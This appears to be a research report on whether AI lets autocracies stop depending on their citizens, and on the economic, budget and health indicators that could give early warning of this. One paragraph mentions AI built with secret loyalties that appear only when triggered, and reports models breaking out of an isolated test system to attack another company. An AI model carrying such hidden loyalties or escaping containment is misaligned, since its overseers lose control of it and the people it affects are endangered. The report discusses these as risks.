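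When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. That September it also excused them from the call-up of reservists. Gunitsky points out that a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all happy. This is co-optation, but like the bonuses for Russian recruits, it reaches only a small part of the population. A ruler who depends heavily on programmers could still have no reason to treat farm workers for tuberculosis.

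The number of engineers could also shrink. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need them for the foreseeable future, but reports meeting a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves.

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the giant data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on one of those models would suddenly have lost access to it.

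That gives leverage to foreign governments but not to citizens. Gulf rulers have long accepted this kind of bargain. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company owned by the American security contractor Erik Prince half a billion dollars to form a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. Foreign soldiers are less likely than local ones to have relatives among the protesters. A ruler who feared being cut off could run a model that anyone can download, such as those released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but would still need chips.

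The models may also be unreliable. Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI company's leaders, or a foreign power, could build in a secret loyalty that appears only when it matters, and that a few compromised systems could pass it on to a whole AI workforce. AI can also go wrong without anyone planning it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they broke out of an isolated system and attacked another AI company, as Schneier describes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. A cautious dictator would hesitate to put such a system in command of the palace guard, and may keep human officers for that reason alone.

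### How many people are still needed

AI has reduced the work of watching people much more than the work of controlling them. In its final years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that a government could now assign an AI agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

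States still need people to make arrests, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey, which is why Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". Xinjiang, in western China, is the clearest case. The authorities there combine biometric records, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population on a scale that PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* calls previously unimaginable. Yet they still needed people to staff checkpoints and guard camps. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in about a year from 2016, while it was building this system.

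Other evidence is mixed. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired somewhat fewer officers a year later. Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, says the committee's software has searched terabytes of video and identified hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. If so, each investigator can pursue more cases, which increases repression without cutting staff. Russia's army still recruits more than 400,000 people a year despite its drones.

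Repression can therefore spread well before the number of police falls. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that countries' average score on a measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They think AI is a big factor, because it has become cheap enough for governments with little administrative capacity. The score also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, so AI can't explain all of the rise.

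International agreements might keep some people involved. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even a strict version would do little to preserve citizens' leverage. One officer approving the targets of 1,000 drones would satisfy it, and a ruler would have to keep only that officer loyal, whereas an infantry brigade has thousands of soldiers who might refuse orders. Nothing reported about the agreement covers the police.

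### Tools for citizens

Citizens can use AI against governments too. In 2016 Brazilian activists released Rosie, a program that checks the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones. Page expects AI agents to make such checks easy for everyone, so that a politician who contradicted last year's promise would hear about it within minutes. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. But ordinary internet searches helped about as much, so AI may add less than Page hopes. Page also says that this depends on AI agents serving their individual users, with companies having little central influence over the answers. An autocrat could easily prevent that by licensing every chatbot in the country.

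Feldstein and Joshi give examples of protesters and voters who removed governments with the help of digital tools. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young people used phones and social media to spread anger about nepotism and forced their leaders out. In Hungary, voters unseated a powerful incumbent after activists exposed corruption and got around media loyal to the state. These tools were mostly not AI, and Hungary still held elections that the government could lose. In Bangladesh, the protesters needed the army not to shoot.

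AI could help protesters organise and help states enforce order at the same time. In the revolt model of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, with the earlier figures of 50 for the gain from winning and 10 for the cost of taking part, people revolt if ρ, the chance of success, is above 0.2. Suppose AI helps protesters organise and raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.4. If machines then replaced the soldiers who might have refused to shoot, and ρ fell to 0.1, nobody would revolt, even with AI still helping them organise. The political scientist Molly Roberts, interviewed in Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, expects AI to follow the pattern of social media, which helped protesters at some times and repressive governments at others, depending on who was using it better.

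### Better services from the same machines

AI that lets a state read every file could also help it find children who have missed vaccinations. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI as capable as human experts could make many government decisions better and more cheaply than officials. Its example is the American tax authority, which audits poor claimants of one tax credit at high rates, partly because its simple software can handle only simple returns. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. More capable AI could take account of people's circumstances and also audit the complicated returns of the rich.

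Accurate software doesn't help if nobody acts on its findings. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI system correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department had no clear procedure for following up. Similarly, a health ministry could identify unvaccinated children but have no nurses to send to them. Cheaper administration would help most where the state already has the staff and roads to deliver services.

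Bullock and colleagues borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to provide services and society is strong enough to restrain it. AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state too much control or by giving private groups the means to escape the state's control. They recommend keeping humans in oversight roles and using technology that protects privacy. They also worry about perfect enforcement. A police officer can overlook a driver who rolls slowly through an empty junction, but a camera connected to AI would fine every driver who did so. Discretion allows officials to be corrupt, but it also allows them to soften bad laws.

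An autocrat who cared only about staying in power and collecting revenue would use AI to provide better services as long as healthy, educated citizens remained worth more to the regime than the services cost. AI lowers both amounts, and the result depends on which falls further. The figures below are invented:

| | Before AI | AI replaces some people | AI replaces nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
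| Extra tax from healthier workers | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Fitter soldiers and officials | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Unrest prevented | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Total value of the clinics to the ruler | 120 | 70 | 15 |
| Cost of the clinics | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The ruler gains 20 from the clinics both before AI and in the middle case, so citizens keep their clinics even though the ruler needs citizens much less. In the last case the ruler would lose 35 by keeping the clinics, and so closes them unless goodwill or a wish to be popular is worth at least that much. An autocracy could therefore provide better health care for years while its people were losing the power to insist on it. In a democracy, clinics have added value because closing them would lose the government votes, provided that whoever controls the machines would still hand over power after losing an election.

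## Which indicators would give early warning

Health statistics will give a late warning if people can lose their leverage over the state years before their clinics close. Observers also need figures that change sooner and that a government can't easily fake or withhold. The best historical test is the Soviet Union in the 1970s, when outsiders tried to judge the state's future from its death rates, especially infant mortality.

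### Soviet infant deaths as a signal

The official Soviet infant mortality rate fell from 1950 to 1971 and then began to rise. The government stopped publishing it in the mid-1970s, so Christopher Davis, a specialist in Soviet health care, and Murray Feshbach, an American demographer, reconstructed the trend from scattered Soviet reports. In 1980 they estimated that the rate had risen by more than a third between 1970 and 1975. They suspected causes such as drinking and smoking by mothers, repeated abortions, poor medical care and flu. Nick Eberstadt, who reviewed their work in The New York Review of Books, added that death rates since 1960 had risen by almost 20% for people in their fifties and by more than 30% for people in their forties.

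Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society* quotes a 1976 book in which Emmanuel Todd, a young French researcher, predicted that "an astonished world" would watch the Soviet Union dissolve in ten, twenty or thirty years. He used figures including infant mortality, suicide rates and productivity, according to TheArticle's *Defeat of the West?*. The Soviet Union broke up fifteen years after the book came out.

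Todd was right about the state, but the rise in infant deaths was probably much smaller than it looked. Anderson and Silver (1986), in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union*, argued that the evidence for a real increase was weak, because the reported rate also rises when officials record more of the deaths. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 babies die and registrars record 70% of those deaths, which gives a reported rate of 21. If they start recording 90%, the reported rate rises by 29%, to 27, even though the same number of babies die.

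A demographer writing under the name Maksudov found signs of this in Central Asia and the Caucasus. The rate there had apparently dropped by more than a fifth in 1960, stayed flat for twelve years and then jumped by half in four years. If it had really risen about as fast as in Russia and Ukraine, by some 10%, registrars must previously have missed about 30% of the deaths. On that assumption, the rise for the whole country was only 10 to 15%. The CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982), a memo with Maksudov's article attached, also concluded that better reporting could explain much of the increase. Data the Soviet government released in the late 1980s also suggested this.

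Even a constant infant mortality rate meant the Soviet Union was falling behind. Maksudov noted that nearly every other country that kept count was reducing its infant deaths.

The adult figures gave a more reliable warning. The CIA analysts estimated that men's life expectancy fell from 66 years in 1965 to 62 in 1980, mostly because of heart disease. Anderson and Silver report in *The Changing Shape of Soviet Mortality, 1958-1985* that a Soviet life table for 1984–85 showed higher mortality than in the early 1970s for men over 25 and women over 45, though they thought better records might explain much of the change above age 60. Life expectancy at age 15, which infant deaths can't affect, fell further behind western Europe's throughout the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Man-made Disaster*.

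None of these figures showed in advance when or how the state would fall. In October 1986 the government published infant mortality rates for the first time in 12 years. The rate rose from 24.7 per 1,000 in 1970 to 27.3 in 1980, then fell to 26 in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign then added about 2.5 years to life expectancy, a demographer explains in Meduza's *No births, no deaths, no data* (2025). Health was therefore better just before the collapse than at the start of the decade. Todd's forecast also allowed a range of twenty years. He later declared that the United States was in decline too, according to his publisher, Little, Brown, and that forecast has been less accurate so far.

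Eberstadt's explanation of the neglect is more useful for choosing indicators. Health's share of the Soviet state budget fell from 6.6% around 1965 to 5.2% in 1978. The leaders needed money for investment and would not take it from the army. They were afraid to let food run short, since empty shops had helped bring down Nikita Khrushchev, but they could save on hospitals because few people would notice. If he is right, rulers will cut the least visible services first, so bread prices and well-stocked shops will be poor indicators.

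The Soviet Union was short of workers throughout these years, so observers who tracked only how much the state needed its people would have seen no reason to worry.

### Inflated figures and missing ones

Outsiders have good reason to doubt the growth figures that autocracies publish. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of light at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Night light generally increases as an economy grows, and a statistics office can't edit the satellite data. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies, and Martinez estimates that they exaggerate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy whose economy grows 2% a year would report 2.7%, and after ten years it would report total growth of 31% instead of 22%.

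The gap remained after Martínez allowed for differences in economic structure and level of development, which might lead autocracies to produce less light for the same output. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks, which manipulation explains better than differences in street lighting do. But 35% is an average, so it can't be used to correct any single country's figures.

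A government that exaggerates its economic growth makes neglect easier to detect with the test for decoupling, provided that it publishes honest death rates. The exaggeration raises the country's reported income, so child survival looks worse relative to income than it really is.

Many regimes would rather withhold death rates than publish them. Russia has not disclosed its battlefield losses since September 2022 (Hancock, *Official Data Shows 450,000 Russians Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating*, 2026). A February 2023 law lets the government "temporarily suspend" access to any official data, according to Shukiurov, and since 2024 nobody has been able to calculate mortality rates from public sources. In July 2025 the statistics agency, Rosstat, dropped births, deaths, migration and total population from its monthly report (The Moscow Times, *Rosstat Stops Publishing Monthly Population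 Data Amid War Deaths, Demographic Crisis*, 2025). Russian Life (2025) reported that more than half of the indicators on the state's statistics portal were unavailable or long out of date.

In November and December 2026, at least seven Russian regions also closed public access to the parts of their maternal and child health programmes that cover infant and maternal mortality and the condition of maternity hospitals, according to Meduza's *Russian births hit their lowest point in nearly 200 years* (2026). Most of them marked the pages "For Official Use Only", and the Amur region now approves its programme as a secret document.

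The leaked Rosstat records offer a rare chance to check whether a government that hides figures also falsifies them. Their yearly death totals matched those Rosstat had published, so it seems to have withheld figures without making up false ones. The causes of death are less reliable. Shukiurov found that since 2022 officials had been classifying more deaths as "undetermined intent" and fewer as homicide or suicide. Independent estimates were fairly accurate. In July 2025 Meduza published a demographer's guess that male life expectancy had dropped to 66, and the leaked records put it at 65.3 for that year.

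China has withheld some figures and redefined others. In June 2023 urban unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3%. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the rate, and when it resumed in January 2024 it excluded students and reported 14.9%. The civil affairs ministry also omitted the number of cremations from its report for the last quarter of 2022, when covid was spreading nationwide after zero-covid ended.

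#### What a missing figure is worth

The disappearance of a welfare statistic can be a sign that welfare is getting worse. Suppose welfare is getting worse in 20 of 100 autocracies, and that in a given year 30% of those 20 governments stop publishing the relevant figure, compared with 2% of the other 80. On average, 6 governments where welfare is getting worse and 1.6 of the others would stop publishing. If a government stops publishing the figure, the chance that welfare is getting worse there is therefore about 80%, up from 20%.

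The real odds are unknown and probably less favourable, because governments withhold data for several reasons. According to Shukiurov, Russia did so partly to stop researchers and journalists from working out its war losses, but someone who knew only that the data were missing might have blamed the hospitals. Deaths also jumped by about 15% in April 2025 after a flu epidemic, and the demographer in Meduza thought this alone could explain the first cuts to published data. In poorer countries, the money for collecting data may run out. Early in 2025 the American government ended its funding for the largest programme of health surveys in developing countries.

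A halt in publication also comes late as a warning. The Soviet and Chinese governments stopped publishing after the figures had turned bad, so the halt confirmed trouble more than it predicted it. A halt is most useful as a warning when the last published figures still looked healthy. The demographer in Meduza also noted that Rosstat still published two regional fertility rates, apparently because Moscow judges governors by them. Without the underlying birth counts, nobody can check whether the governors are telling the truth.

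### Four groups of indicators

Decoupling involves how much a state needs its people, how it spends its money, how well its people live and how powerful it is, so observers need at least one figure for each.

| Group | Indicator | Main sources | Frequency and delay | How easy to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Share of revenue from taxes on work and consumption | Finance ministries, OECD, IMF | Yearly, one to two years late | Moderately: funds outside the budget go uncounted |
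| Dependence | Soldiers and police needed per unit of force | Defence yearbooks, UN police counts, job advertisements | Yearly for armies, irregular for police | Easy, especially for police |
| Budget | Military and internal security against health, education and transfers | Budget laws, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, World Health Organization | Yearly; plans appear early, final health accounts about two years late | Easy: secret items and relabelling |
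| Outcomes | Infant mortality | Birth and death registers, household surveys | Yearly for registers, every few years for surveys | Moderately for registers, hard for surveys |
| Outcomes | Child height | Household surveys | Every few years, about a year late | Hard if outsiders do the measuring |
| Outcomes | Undernourishment | UN Food and Agriculture Organization | Yearly, about a year late | Moderately: the model relies on official food figures |
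| Outcomes | Life expectancy against income | Registers, UN estimates, national accounts | Yearly, one to two years late | Moderately |
| Power | Military strength | Defence yearbooks, satellite images | Yearly | Hard for ships and bases, easier for quality |
| Power | AI computing capacity | Company reports, satellite images, electricity connections | Every few months | Hard to hide the buildings, easy to hide their use |
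| Power | GDP × GDP per head | National accounts | Yearly, a few months late | Easy |

#### Dependence

The tax share should be corrected for taxes that people pay out of state benefits. Suppose a government raises 40 from wages, 30 from sales taxes and 30 from oil and company profits. It seems to rely on ordinary people for 70% of its revenue. But if a third of what shoppers spend comes from state benefits, 10 of the 30 from sales taxes is the government's own money coming back, and only 60% of revenue depends on what people earn. The correction would matter more each year in a country where benefits were replacing wages because of AI.

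For soldiers and police, the useful indicator is how many people the state needs to produce a given amount of force, which can be roughly tracked as personnel per million dollars of budget. If an army goes from 400,000 soldiers and a $40 billion budget to 200,000 soldiers and $80 billion at constant prices, its ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. Modern armies tend to become more expensive per soldier, so a fall is a warning sign only when it is faster than in similar countries. The headcount should be reported too, since Russia has added drones without needing fewer recruits.

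#### Budgets

Budgets are the quickest figures to obtain, and observers can compare a government's plan with its earlier plan for the same year, as with Russia's plans for 2027. They should track both each sector's share of the budget and its spending per person, because health's share of African budgets fell without a clear fall in health spending per person. Budget data are weakest on internal security spending, which autocracies often hide, although a ruler who needs fewer people would have most reason to spend there.

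#### Outcomes

Household surveys can measure child mortality even where officials falsify registers or keep them carelessly. Interviewers ask mothers about every child they have had and whether each is still alive. When the DHS Program compared its American-funded surveys with official rates in former Soviet republics, the surveys showed far more infant deaths in Central Asia than governments had reported. Survey teams can also measure the children, and such measurements helped expose both Soviet stagnation and the gap between the two Koreas.

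Infant mortality is the most common outcome measure, but vaccines and foreign aid can keep it falling while other aspects of welfare get worse. The Soviet case suggests also tracking the death rate of working-age adults, which few governments can lower with one cheap campaign, and counting war deaths separately where possible.

#### Power

Beckley estimates a country's net resources by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per head. Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion, one with 10 million people and the other with 100 million. The first scores ten times higher, because the second must feed and house ten times as many people from the same output. Beckley points out that nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but still lost the Opium Wars.

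The formula counts GDP twice, so it also counts exaggeration twice. If ten years of inflated growth leave official GDP 7% too high, the score is about 15% too high. Beckley can treat GDP per head as a sign of a healthy and productive population because high output has usually needed one so far. But if machines doubled output in an AI economy while households stayed as poor as before, the score would quadruple. It might still fairly measure the state's power, but it would no longer be evidence of how its people were doing. Household consumption per head should be reported next to it.

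Computing capacity is an early sign that a state could replace people with AI, but a data centre adds to a ruler's power only if the ruler decides what runs on it. The centre that American companies will operate in Abu Dhabi therefore should not count in full towards the United Arab Emirates' capacity.

### What should move first

If AI causes decoupling, states' dependence on their citizens should fall first, then social budgets, then welfare. A ruler who cuts clinics while still relying on workers' taxes loses money, so cuts are safe only after other revenue has arrived. Welfare should fall later than budgets because ministers can change budgets every year, while the health and education of today's adults reflect conditions in earlier decades.

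Here is an invented country, Verania, with a steady population. Its government spends 30% of GDP throughout, and AI doubles output in ten years.

| Year | Revenue from work and consumption taxes | Soldiers and police per 1,000 people | Health, education and benefits, share of budget | Child deaths per 1,000 births (best at that income) | GDP × GDP per head (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
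| 0 | 70% | 10 | 45% | 20 (12) | 100 |
| 2 | 66% | 10 | 45% | 19 (11) | 112 |
| 4 | 58% | 9 | 44% | 18 (10) | 144 |
| 6 | 50% | 7 | 40% | 18 (9) | 196 |
| 8 | 43% | 5 | 35% | 18 (8) | 272 |
| 10 | 38% | 4 | 31% | 18 (7) | 400 |

By year 4, the tax share has dropped by 12 points, while the social budget has barely changed. The social share is clearly down by year 6. Child deaths stop falling but never rise, and the gap to the best countries at the same income grows from 8 to 11. Social spending is 38% higher in year 10 than at the start, so a researcher who looked only at the amount spent would find no cut. But nurses' pay has risen with the economy, so the extra money buys little extra care.

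Publication delays make the differences larger. Observers would see the tax figures for year 4 in year 5 or 6, and the budget for year 6 when parliament passed it. Results from a household survey in year 8 would appear in year 9. Anyone who waited for the survey would lose three or four years of warning.

Two things could change this order. A ruler who expects machines to replace workers might stop building schools before tax figures change. Surveillance can also make it easier for a state to keep people compliant while it still needs their taxes. The Chinese counties Xu studied held back welfare spending within two years of getting the police databases, though their economies depended on labour as much as ever.

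#### One false alarm and one missed case

Suppose that Verania's neighbour, Ostrava Bay, exports copper. The price triples, mining companies pay huge profits taxes, and the share of revenue from work and consumption drops from 70% to 55% in three years. An observer who treats a 10-point fall as a warning would raise the alarm. But the government spends the money on clinics, social spending rises from 45% to 47% of the budget, and when the copper price falls, the share of revenue from work and consumption returns to 68%. To link a fall in the state's dependence on its citizens to AI, observers would have to check that the new revenue came from AI and that the state was employing fewer people for the same work.

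In a third country, Kesh, foreign companies own the AI and the government still relies on sales taxes, so the tax share falls only from 70% to 69%. Health spending stays at 12% of the budget. But the police now know who might organise a protest. The government closes rural clinics and spends the savings on a hospital for officials, which appears under the same budget heading. It reports that child deaths have fallen from 20 per 1,000 to 15. In year 9 a foreign team surveys 8,000 households and finds 24 per 1,000. None of the official indicators shows the change, because none measures how much the ruler needs people to stay quiet.

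False alarms would probably be more common than missed cases, because few countries would be decoupling at any one time. Suppose five of 90 autocracies were. Tax shares alone might catch four of them but also set off 20 false alarms, so one warning in six would be right. Waiting for social budgets to fall as well might catch three, with four false alarms, but about two years later. It makes sense to respond to the first warning with something cheap, such as a household survey, and to save decisions about sanctions or aid for the second.

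### Attempts to measure lost influence

Nobody seems to have published a yearly index of how much states need their citizens, but several research groups have measured related quantities.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose separating AI's share of GDP from the shares of labour and capital, estimating how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and tracking whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand without AI. Most of these measures still lack data. AI's share of GDP would be the closest to the dependence group of indicators, but national accounts record an AI company's profits in the same way as any other company's.

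Since February 2025, the AI company Anthropic has published an Economic Index that sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude by the kind of work involved and by whether users delegate a whole task or work through it with Claude. The share of conversations in which users delegated the task rose from 27% to 39% in roughly the first eight months. The index covers one company's customers and has no figures for governments, but it is frequent and prompt. A similar count of officials' use of AI would be valuable.

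In January 2026, researchers including two contributors to *Gradual Disempowerment* published a study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe ones in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This measures influence over individuals and has little bearing on whether a government depends on their taxes.

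Of these indicators, the digital repression score that Feldstein and Joshi report is the most directly political. It measures what governments do to citizens online, so it would rise in a country such as Kesh, but it can't show whether the government is using repression in place of services such as clinics.

### Data that nobody collects yet

Tax offices know how much tax AI companies and data-centre owners pay, but few report it separately. The OECD already collects comparable tax figures from many countries and could add a category for AI companies, broken down into taxes on profits, sales and electricity. Profits that ordinary firms make from AI would be harder to measure. Tax offices could ask firms to report their spending on AI and on wages in their tax returns, which would at least show whether spending is shifting from wages to AI.

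The largest gap in the budget indicators is the lack of comparable figures for police, secret services and interior troops. The IMF has a standard budget heading for public order and safety, and it could insist on complete figures when it lends money. Rulers would resist, and Russia and China don't borrow from it. For those two countries, researchers would have to use purchasing notices, job advertisements and leaks, as they have done to study Chinese facial recognition and recruitment in Xinjiang.

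No public source tracks how many people a state needs to run its machines. Defence yearbooks list soldiers and tanks, but not the number of operators per drone or strikes approved per officer. Military researchers could already estimate these figures for Ukraine and Russia from interviews and captured equipment. Governments that announce AI officials could publish how many of their decisions no human reviews. The Futian district in Shenzhen, which assigns a responsible official to each digital employee, presumably has the records.

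Regular height surveys are missing where they would be most useful. North Korea's last one with UN support was in 2017. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, has the methods and staff to repeat it if the government lets its staff in. Without a new survey, researchers can use defectors' heights and satellite estimates of harvests, though people who manage to leave are not typical of those who stay.

Acquiescence is the hardest thing to measure. Besides matching Chinese county budgets with police purchases of AI, researchers could track how often rulers reverse unpopular decisions after protests, and whether such reversals become rarer where surveillance is heaviest. Governments can censor reports of protests, so a fall in both recorded protests and recorded concessions could mean contentment, fear or missing reports.
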